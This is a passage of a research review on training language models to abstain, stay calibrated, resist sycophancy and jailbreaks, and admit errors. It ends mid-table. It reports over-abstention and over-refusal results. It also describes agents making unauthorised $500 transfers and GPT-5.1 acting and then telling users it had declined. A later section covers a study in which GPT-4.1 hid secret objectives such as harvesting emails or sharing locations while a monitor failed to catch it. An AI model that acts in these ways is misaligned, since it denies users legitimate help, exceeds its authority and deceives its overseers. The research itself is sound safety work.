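Answering gains points on average only when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The penalty is printed as 2 in the paper, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Setting t to zero removes the penalty, which gives ordinary scoring.

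Announcing the threshold matters as much as the penalty. If the instructions leave it out, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and no fixed level of caution suits every examiner. If they include it, one model can do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. That would be a real disposition, but it is hard to train. Wu and colleagues' model barely responded to thresholds in its prompts.

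### Sorting questions into known and unknown

Many developers teach abstention by example instead of using a threshold. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer asks the model every question in a training set and marks its answers. The developer keeps the correct answer for each question the model got right and replaces it with "I don't know" for each question the model got wrong, then fine-tunes the model on both groups. R-Tuning, a widely used version, adds little to this procedure.

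A single attempt is a poor guide to what a model knows, because the model may guess correctly, or know the answer but be marked wrong for its formatting. Training examples near the edge of the model's knowledge therefore contradict one another. To address this, An and colleagues trained a probe to separate known from unknown questions and kept only the quarter of questions furthest from the probe's dividing line. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on TriviaQA and scored it on a 100-point scale that combines answering what it knows with declining what it doesn't. Compared with R-Tuning, their filter raised the score from 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 63.5 to 68.3 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions outside the training data. With Qwen3-8B, the gain on SciQ was only half a point, so noisy labels are at most part of the problem.

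A more serious difficulty is that "I don't know" is the same answer every time, so a model can fit the training examples by learning which kinds of question usually get that answer, such as questions about where minor politicians were born.

Results on new datasets suggest that models learn cues of this kind. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions built from fixed templates, and tested it on three other datasets. The table gives the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly. SE-Tuning is like R-Tuning but sorts questions by how much the model's repeated answers vary in meaning.

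| Training on ParaRel | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| SE-Tuning | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| RL on the SE-Tuning data | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| An and Xu's reward | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

R-Tuning lowered the model's score by 8 percentage points on ParaRel, 42 on TriviaQA and 51 on SciQ, mainly because of over-abstention, where the model declined questions it could have answered. Testing only on ParaRel would have overstated how well the model had learned the limits of its knowledge.

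The two middle rows compare fine-tuning with RL on the same data, and RL preserved far more correct answers on TriviaQA and SciQ. An and Xu's own method also uses RL. The model writes an answer and then "sure" or "unsure", and they count "unsure" as abstaining. During training, the model produces ten answers to each question, and a second model groups them by meaning. "Sure" earns a reward if at least half of the ten answers mean the same as the one it labels, and "unsure" earns it otherwise. An and Xu also had to reward correct answers. Without that reward, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could get the full reward by giving wrong answers that differed in meaning and labelling them "unsure". Even with the reward for correct answers, the model's correct answers fell by 7 to 15 points on the three new datasets.

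Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, show that abstention rates are easy to change. In four small models, they estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected abstention, picked 2.5% of the data, and replaced the responses with varied ways of declining, leaving the questions unchanged. Models trained on the altered data declined more unanswerable questions, and they declined fewer when the replacement responses gave answers instead. The study did not check whether the models knew the answers to the questions involved. A higher abstention rate is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge.

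### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions call for abstention however much the model knows. If someone says their dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, the right response is to ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary information, as in the dog example, while others involve false premises, unsolved problems, matters of opinion or events too recent for the model to know about. Some are ordinary mathematics and science problems with the background information deleted. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

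Abstention varied so much between datasets that it does not look like one general tendency. Across the 20 models tested, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly 100% on one set of unsolved problems to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. More accurate models were better at abstaining on incomplete arithmetic problems but worse on questions about recent events. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters getting similar average scores.

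Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which their developers had made them. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most with answerable questions. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention also fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict.

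AbstentionBench's published results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current models would score. Newer models are still bad at abstaining in other tests, which cover logic problems and tool use.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to train abstention directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 4,600 examples drawn from AbstentionBench's sources, with reasoning written by a larger model. They then applied RL on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" scored 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing or wrong added 0.7. On answerable questions, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1.

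This reward differs from Kalai and colleagues' proposal because, on an answerable question, it penalises admitting ignorance more than giving a wrong answer. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and thinks the question has none with probability u. A guess scores zero. Abstaining with a good explanation scores u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1 on average, which beats guessing only if u is above 50%. With a bad explanation, the average is 1.3u − 1, so u must exceed 77%. The model therefore maximises its reward by abstaining when the question looks faulty and guessing when it looks sound, even if it doesn't know the answer.

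On Abstain-Test, whose questions mostly come from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, the model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. On two datasets absent from training, refusals rose much less, from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware, though the SelfAware gain still removed about half the remaining failures. Wrong refusals of answerable questions rose from 15.3% to 16.8% on Abstain-QA, but Liang and colleagues do not report them for SelfAware.

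Their comparisons on Abstain-Test give a fuller picture of the cost:

| Version of the 3B model | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for wrong refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
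| Training without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 kept its performance on answerable questions, because its accuracy rose and its wrong refusals grew by only 1.6 points. That is true compared with the original model. But the model in the last row is closer to a compute-matched baseline, and Abstain-R1 is about 10 points less accurate than that model. Abstain-R1 also refuses a fifth of the questions it should answer, while the last-row model refuses almost none. Training never rewarded the last-row model for abstaining, and it nearly stopped doing so.

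The second row suggests that much of the gain came from showing the model the desired behaviour. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised refusals most of the way to the trained model's level. Apparently the original model could already recognise many faulty questions but did not treat "I don't know" as an acceptable reply.

### A confidence score in place of a refusal

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict, before answering, how likely it is to be right, instead of training it to refuse. They call their goal honesty, but what they trained is closer to calibration. Their method, EliCal, adds a small output for this prediction and keeps the original weights fixed, so answers do not get worse. The added parts first learn to predict how often the model's repeated answers to a question will agree,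 which requires no answer key. They then learn from a much smaller set of questions with marked answers.

To test this, Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench from ten sets of factual questions. Five sets supplied 560,000 training questions, and the other five were used only for testing. With Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 marked questions, EliCal reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on the five unseen sets. Training on 1,000 marked questions without the first stage reached 0.77, and training on all 560,000 reached 0.86. The first stage alone reached 0.70, no better than directly checking whether repeated answers agreed. Both methods are limited because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

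Most of these datasets draw on Wikipedia and ask for short free-form answers, so the unseen sets were fairly similar to the training data. The multiple-choice exams in MMLU were a harder test. EliCal separated right answers from wrong ones on these exams better than the one-stage method did, even when the one-stage method was trained on all 560,000 marked questions. Learning to predict agreement across many questions seems to have given EliCal a signal that depends less on the question format.

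EliCal can cause over-abstention only when someone uses its score to withhold answers, and the amount then depends on the cut-off. Ni and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each test set, using a fifth of its questions, and reported how often the resulting decision matched whether the answer was right. That measure does not distinguish correct answers withheld from wrong answers given. The ranking of answers carried over to new datasets, but the cut-off had to be fitted again for each one. Calibration training showed a similar weakness on new subjects, where the ranking of answers was better than the absolute levels of confidence.

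### Abstention set off by the answer options

The list of permitted answers can affect how often a model abstains, which suggests that abstention doesn't come only from self-knowledge. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding the same option to four-way multiple-choice questions changed very little.

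GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the problems in one logic set and 5.6% of the questions in a multiple-choice set. Without that option, it had scored 61.9% and 50.6% respectively. Allowing for lucky guesses, it could solve about a quarter of the logic problems and a third of the multiple-choice questions. That difference in difficulty is too small to explain why it abstained twelve times as often on the logic problems. A likelier explanation is that "the premises don't settle this" is a normal answer to a logic problem, whereas an exam question almost always has a correct answer among its options.

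Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it nearly as often. The researchers take this as evidence that the extra option triggers abstention and that the models are imitating the outward form of abstention. The test is less decisive than it sounds because one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty", so it had inferred what the option might be for.

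Their next test also allows two readings. They removed the extra option from the problems on which models had abstained, and the models then got about 66% right, where chance is 50%. If the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they could solve only about a third of these. Under a rule of answering only when at least 75% likely to be right, they would have been correct to abstain on the group as a whole. The written reasoning gives stronger evidence, since in 40.6% of the abstentions it had reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". When asked afterwards, the models attributed their abstentions to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases.

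In small Gemma models, the effect was stronger after instruction tuning (the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) than before. The largest Gemma models showed little difference. Ling and colleagues suggest that training examples use the same words for questions nobody can answer and questions the model can't answer, so a small model never learns to tell them apart. R-Tuning's data has the same flaw.

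### Holding back from an action

When a model can take actions, abstaining too late may be useless. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one should check for seats before it cancels. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs in a single respect that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a failed tool. An agent gets credit only if it completes the sound task and declines or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

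The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of the faulty ones. Abstaining too much was a smaller problem than abstaining too little for every model except Opus 4.7, which passed 79.0% of the faulty tasks and 76.5% of the sound ones. A model that completed the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the faulty version.

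Liu and colleagues did not give the same models a question-answering test, so their results do not directly show whether a model that admits ignorance in conversation also holds back when acting. The nearest comparison is between two kinds of task in their benchmark. Half the tasks ask only for a report or an analysis, and half ask the agent to change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file. Models abstained correctly on 61.8% of the faulty reporting tasks and 58.5% of the faulty action tasks, so the prospect of doing something irreversible did not make them more careful. The kind of fault mattered much more, with average scores on pairs ranging from 28% when sources conflicted to 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool.

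Only some of the errors happened because the model failed to notice the problem. When the fault came to light during the task, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had returned the relevant information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. In about 10% of its attempts at faulty action tasks, GPT-5.1 carried out the action and then told the user that it had declined.

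Newer models are not reliably better at the faulty tasks. Between the generations tested, Claude models improved on them by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at them and better at the sound tasks.

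## Training models to agree with themselves

Training for calibration or abstention usually requires knowing which answers are right. Consistency is easier to train because a developer can ask a model the same question in two forms and check whether the answers match, even when nobody knows the correct answer. But a model can pass this check by giving the same wrong answer twice.

Researchers use "consistency" for several properties. One is stability, which means that irrelevant changes to a prompt, such as rewording it or adding a remark about what the user believes, don't change the answer. Another is agreement among repeated samples from the same prompt, which can differ because models choose their words partly at random. The third is coherence between answers to linked questions. A model that always gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain is stable and agrees with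 itself, but it is incoherent.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for all such relations in the same way, by scoring groups of answers together instead of one at a time. A group scores 0 if its answers stand in the right relation and −1 if they don't, and training raises the average score alongside the usual objectives. They hope that training on some consistency relations will teach models to respect others, just as training on some instructions teaches models to follow instructions in formats they have never seen. They present this as a possibility, not a result, and warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving very cautious answers.

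### Giving the same answer under pressure

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-tested method, bias-augmented consistency training, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The developer asks the model a multiple-choice question in neutral form and keeps its reasoning and answer. The developer then adds a line such as "I think the answer is B" and fine-tunes the model to give its original response to the altered question, without checking whether that response was right. The added line suggests a random option, which is sometimes correct. If the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggested.

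Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way on users' suggestions alone, then tested it on nine kinds of pressure, using questions from datasets not used in training. Their control model received the same amount of training on its own answers to unaltered questions. Most rows of the table show how many percentage points the pressure added to the model's rate of choosing a particular wrong answer. The rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of options show how often the model changed its answer.

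| Pressure | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact draws attention to an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
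| Average of the eight kinds not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The control accounts for about a third of the average improvement on new kinds of pressure, and the rest is good evidence of transfer. But the transfer was uneven, and training had no additional effect on sensitivity to the order of options, perhaps because that prompt contains no added text for the model to ignore. Variety in the training data also mattered. Chua and colleagues found an average reduction of 37% on new pressures when they trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, but 20% when they used only one version.

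Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried matching the model's activations instead of its output. If the activations on an altered prompt were the same as on the clean one, the model should behave as if the addition were not there. To test this, they copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered one. The model then resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Their training method, activation consistency training, needs no target response. It penalises the squared distance between the two sets of activations over the text that both prompts end with.

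Both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Before training, the Gemma models resisted wrong suggestions in 49–70% of cases. This rose to 62–80% after output training and 64–82% after activation training. Most models' accuracy on the unaltered questions changed little. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve: output training raised its resistance from 86.0% to 89.2%, and activation training had no clear effect.

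The source of the training answers mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same questions, its resistance fell to 81.4% and its accuracy on unaltered exam questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, accuracy was 89.1%. Training on the older model's answers had made Gemini perform more like that model.

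The researchers also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They used the model's refusal of the original request as the training target for the version with the jailbreak added.

| Model and training | Complied with altered harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
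| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Output training | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation training | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Output training | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation training | 52.2% | 95.2% |

On another set of harmless requests, output training reduced Gemini's answer rate from 89.5% to 77.9%. Both sets have only about 100 requests. The requests are deliberately easy to mistake for harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in to prevent such refusals.

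Still, this side effect suggests that the model did not simply learn to ignore the additions. The training data included only cases where the model had refused the plain request and complied with the altered one, so every target response was a refusal. A model can fit that data by refusing anything that looks suspicious, much as a model trained to answer "I don't know" can learn to abstain too often. A model could not fit the sycophancy data by always responding the same way, because the right response varied from question to question.

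### Whether resistance to one pressure helps with another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the approach to four more kinds of pressure:

- biographical facts in the prompt that lead a model to take on a harmful person's character
- opening words that someone else supplies for the model's reply
- repeated rejection of the model's work, after which some models write as if distressed
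- a phrase from earlier training that switches bad behaviour back on

Output training was effective against all of these pressures. For example, after training on facts about a single historical figure, Gemma 3 27B stopped adopting the identities of 43 others. Supplying the opening of a reply also no longer made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Methods that matched internal activations did worse on these pressures, and they made the response to repeated rejection worse than before training.

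Gautam and colleagues then tested three of their trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on pressures the models had not been trained to resist. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to the original | Compliance with harmful requests | Frustration (0–10) | Extra compliance when the reply is already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, matching activations | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
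| Jailbreaks, matching outputs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Repeated rejection, matching outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues found that training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, and they present this as transfer from one threat to another. But the training did not reduce compliance with harmful requests, which was its target, so resistance to jailbreaks is not what transferred. Irpan and colleagues had used the same basic method to greatly reduce compliance in Gemma 3 27B, so the failure probably came from the details of the training. Gautam and colleagues also did not include a comparison model trained on its own answers to unaltered prompts, and Chua and colleagues found that such training alone reduces sycophancy.

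Training on repeated rejection had the most worrying side effect. It almost eliminated frustration but raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is appropriate when a user rejects a puzzle solution but not when a user asks for something dangerous. A general disposition to disregard irrelevant pressure would not have had this effect. On this evidence, training on one kind of pressure can generalize to new examples of it, such as new personas, but developers can't count on it to generalize to other kinds. This limit would be less surprising if sycophantic lying turned out to be a distinct pattern inside the model.

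Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well when there is no pressure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods. Matching outputs between clean and altered prompts cut reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) by an average of 48.5 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.5. But it raised sycophancy by 10.0 points, and matching activations raised it by 18.8. Output matching still reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, and activation matching did so in 2 of 20.

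Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic, so the "clean" answers were often sycophantic too. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their example of a clean prompt, which only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with. They also propose that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. In their models, sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts to game a test took many forms. Ordinary assistant training seems to offer some protection. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without this training, while the average change was close to zero in the versions with it.

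### Rewarding the majority answer

Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question can serve as a reward when no answer key exists. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to responses that matched it and 0 to the rest. They trained on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers.

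This worked very well in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems. Training on one mathematics benchmark also improved results on the others. The trained models did better than the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied the first training answers, because the votes improved along with the model and later training used the better ones. But on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, having started only a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

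This reward can make a model settle on an error. Suppose a model answers two questions 100 times each and gets each one right 40 times. On the first question, no wrong answer appears more than 20 times, but on the second, a single wrong answer appears 60 times. If training pushes the model all the way to its most common answer, it will always get the first question right and the second one wrong. Average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, so the training looks like a success. But before training, anyone who repeated the second question would have seen the answers split 60–40 and had reason to doubt them, whereas afterwards they would see the same wrong answer every time.

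Later methods try to use only reliable votes. *What If Consensus Lies? (2026)* warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak, and its method accepts a majority answer only if it meets strict criteria. That helps when a weak majority is a sign of error. But in the example above, a rule requiring more than half the votes would discard the question the majority got right and keep the one it got wrong. According to *MS-TTRL (2026)*, most methods of this kind still rely on how often an answer appears.

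Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The majority answer in a small sample may not be the one the model favours, an error that more samples would reduce. Or the model may favour a wrong answer, which no method can generally detect without outside information. Their method addresses only the first error, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

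The same danger exists outside mathematics. In one of Africa and Mani's methods, a model wrote three responses and trained on the one to which it gave the highest probability. This raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 percentage points in the models they had made sycophantic. Training on a single response without selection left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), so choosing the highest-probability response appears to have contributed to the rise.

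### Forecasts that contradict each other

Coherence is a stricter requirement than agreement because it links answers to different questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance that a bill will pass and a 0.5 chance that it will not. If the forecaster treats these probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so the forecaster is certain to lose 20 cents.

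Changing the forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4 removes the sure loss. It also lowers their average Brier score by 0.01, from 0.17 to 0.16 if the bill passes and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it fails. This gain comes only from removing the contradiction, and the forecaster knows no more about the bill than before. If the true chance of passing is 0.7, the forecast that the bill will pass has become worse. Keeping that forecast at 0.7 and changing the 0.5 to 0.3 would also have made the two coherent, but the forecast that the bill will pass would be no more accurate than before.

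Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the same idea to measure incoherence. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee in a market where prices move as the trader buys. For a forecast a that something will happen and a forecast b that it won't, the score is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, it is about 0.043, well above the 0.01 at which the researchers count a check as failed. The corrected forecasts are about 0.60 and 0.40.

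They applied ten checks of this kind to forecasters built from eight language models. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on an event and its negation more than half the time. More coherent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, though the strength of the link depended on the check. One of the best checks tested whether the stated chance of A, multiplied by the stated chance of B given A, matched the stated chance of both. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link exists because stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

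Paleka and colleagues then tested whether making a forecaster more coherent would also make it more accurate. They built a system around GPT-4o mini that generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts for them, and adjusted the forecasts to remove contradictions. Correcting for negations or for paraphrases made the forecasts more coherent on the type of check being corrected, but neither correction reliably improved coherence on other checks or accuracy about real events.

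This counts against Pres and colleagues' hope that consistency on some relations will spread to others. The evidence is limited, because the system adjusted finished forecasts without training the model, and the researchers tried only a few versions. But it does show that, although coherence and accuracy are linked across models, improving one may not improve the other. A model trained on these checks could also exploit them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on negation and paraphrase.

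### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained much better results by looking for coherence across thousands of judgements at once. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

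U = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well a pretrained model with no assistant training can predict each label from the others. If the labels separate sound solutions from flawed ones, the model can work out the pattern and predict a missing label, which it can't do if the labels are random. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

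Trying every combination of labels would be impossible, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. After each change, it resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor early choice. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.0% accuracy on mathematics solutions with these labels and 78.1% with the true ones. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA with these labels and 92.0% with the true ones. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, accuracy was 68.0% with the method's labels and 65.5% with human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. It scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels,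 doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another Claude model did the scoring, so this is weaker evidence than a test with known answers.

Logical rules contributed less to these results than the name "coherence" suggests. Without the penalty for contradictions, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on the choice between two replies the method almost always gave every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable and useless. Most of the success came from the model's ability to recognise a familiar concept in the labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* gives a theoretical reason for this: such methods work when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. The method therefore brings out what a model has learned from human writing, but cannot independently correct what the model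 has learned wrongly.

Wen and colleagues showed one limit of the method with a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. This rule was unrelated to how the model already judged poetry, and the method did no better than guessing.

A more serious failure occurs when the labels are consistent with one another but track the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels, or labels only from an easier task, on public political statements. They asked either whether each statement was true or which political side it favoured. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the question was about truth. Labels based on political leaning can predict one another well, so greater coherence would not have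 revealed the mistake. The methods also performed worse on mathematics solutions when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

Canavan and colleagues used a method that needs less computation than internal coherence maximisation itself, in which the model repeatedly labels examples and uses those labels as a guide for the next round. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy, so internal coherence maximisation may well share the weakness. They also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no true or false answer, but no method reliably gave confident labels to the solutions and uncertain ones to the opinions. Combining several sets of predictions, or adding labelled examples from an easier task to indicate which concept was wanted, only partly solved these problems.

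## Training models to admit factual errors

Consistency training can make a model stick to a false answer. An honest model sometimes has to contradict itself, because it should admit that a statement was untrue when a user asks about it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used quiz questions to teach a model to do this, a method they call self-report fine-tuning, then tested whether the model would also admit to pursuing a secret objective.

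The training set is small, with 770 short dialogues. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appears in two dialogues, one for each answer. For example, when the user asks what the death of cells due to injury or disease is called, the assistant correctly answers "necrosis" in one dialogue and wrongly answers "apoptosis" in the other. In every dialogue, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully.

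Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on everything the assistant writes in these dialogues, including the false answers, so the model learned both to get many such questions wrong and to be truthful about it afterwards. On new questions of the same kind, it answered wrongly 39% of the time and correctly reported whether a first answer was true 96% of the time.

### From quiz questions to secret objectives

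The main test was very different from this training. GPT-4.1 worked through four long tasks, each with a secret objective in its system prompt and an instruction not to reveal it. In two tasks it tutored a user while trying to pass on a suspicious link or obtain the user's email address. In the other two it made travel arrangements while favouring an expensive airline or sharing someone's location with an outsider. A control version of each task had no secret objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between the statement that it had hidden goals beyond helping the user and the statement that it did not.

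They scored the replies with F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of runs with a secret objective in which the model admits to having one. Precision is the share of its admissions that are true.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, on one version of the question, the trained model admitted to a secret objective in 187 of the 200 interrogations about the link task where it had one, and in 22 of the 200 where it did not. Its recall was 93.5% (187/200) and its precision was 89.5% (187/209), for an F1 of 0.91. A model that never admits to a secret objective scores 0, and one that always does scores 0.67 when there are equal numbers of both kinds of run, so only a score well above 0.67 shows that a model can tell the two situations apart.

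Average F1 across the four tasks rose from 0 to 0.98 after training on the most effective question. More general questions also worked, though less well. F1 was 0.84 when the model was asked whether it was being honest and transparent, and 0.89 when it was asked whether it was following its developer's rules. Two questions about harm reached only 0.32 and 0.55. Li and colleagues note that some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. They also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

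The trained model could often describe the objective too. The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered all the details of the location-sharing objective, 55% for the airline and the email address, and 28% for the link. They recovered none from the untrained model.

Interrogations worked best when they opened with a choice between two statements and then moved on to open questions. When the researchers instead began by asking directly what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. When they gave the model a harmless cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something, recovery fell from 55% to 7% on the email task, but the changes on the other three tasks were too small to distinguish from chance.

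After training, the model completed the objectives about as often as before, and a monitoring model was no better at catching it. For example, the model could still share someone's location, even if it later admitted this when asked.

### Why the false first answers matter

To find out what each part of the data contributed, Li and colleagues trained one version of the model only on the honest replies and another only on the first answers, half of which were false. The table compares the two versions on new quiz questions and on a separate test in which a user asks for something the system prompt forbids.

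| Training | First answers correct | Truthful about a first answer | Followed the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 72% |
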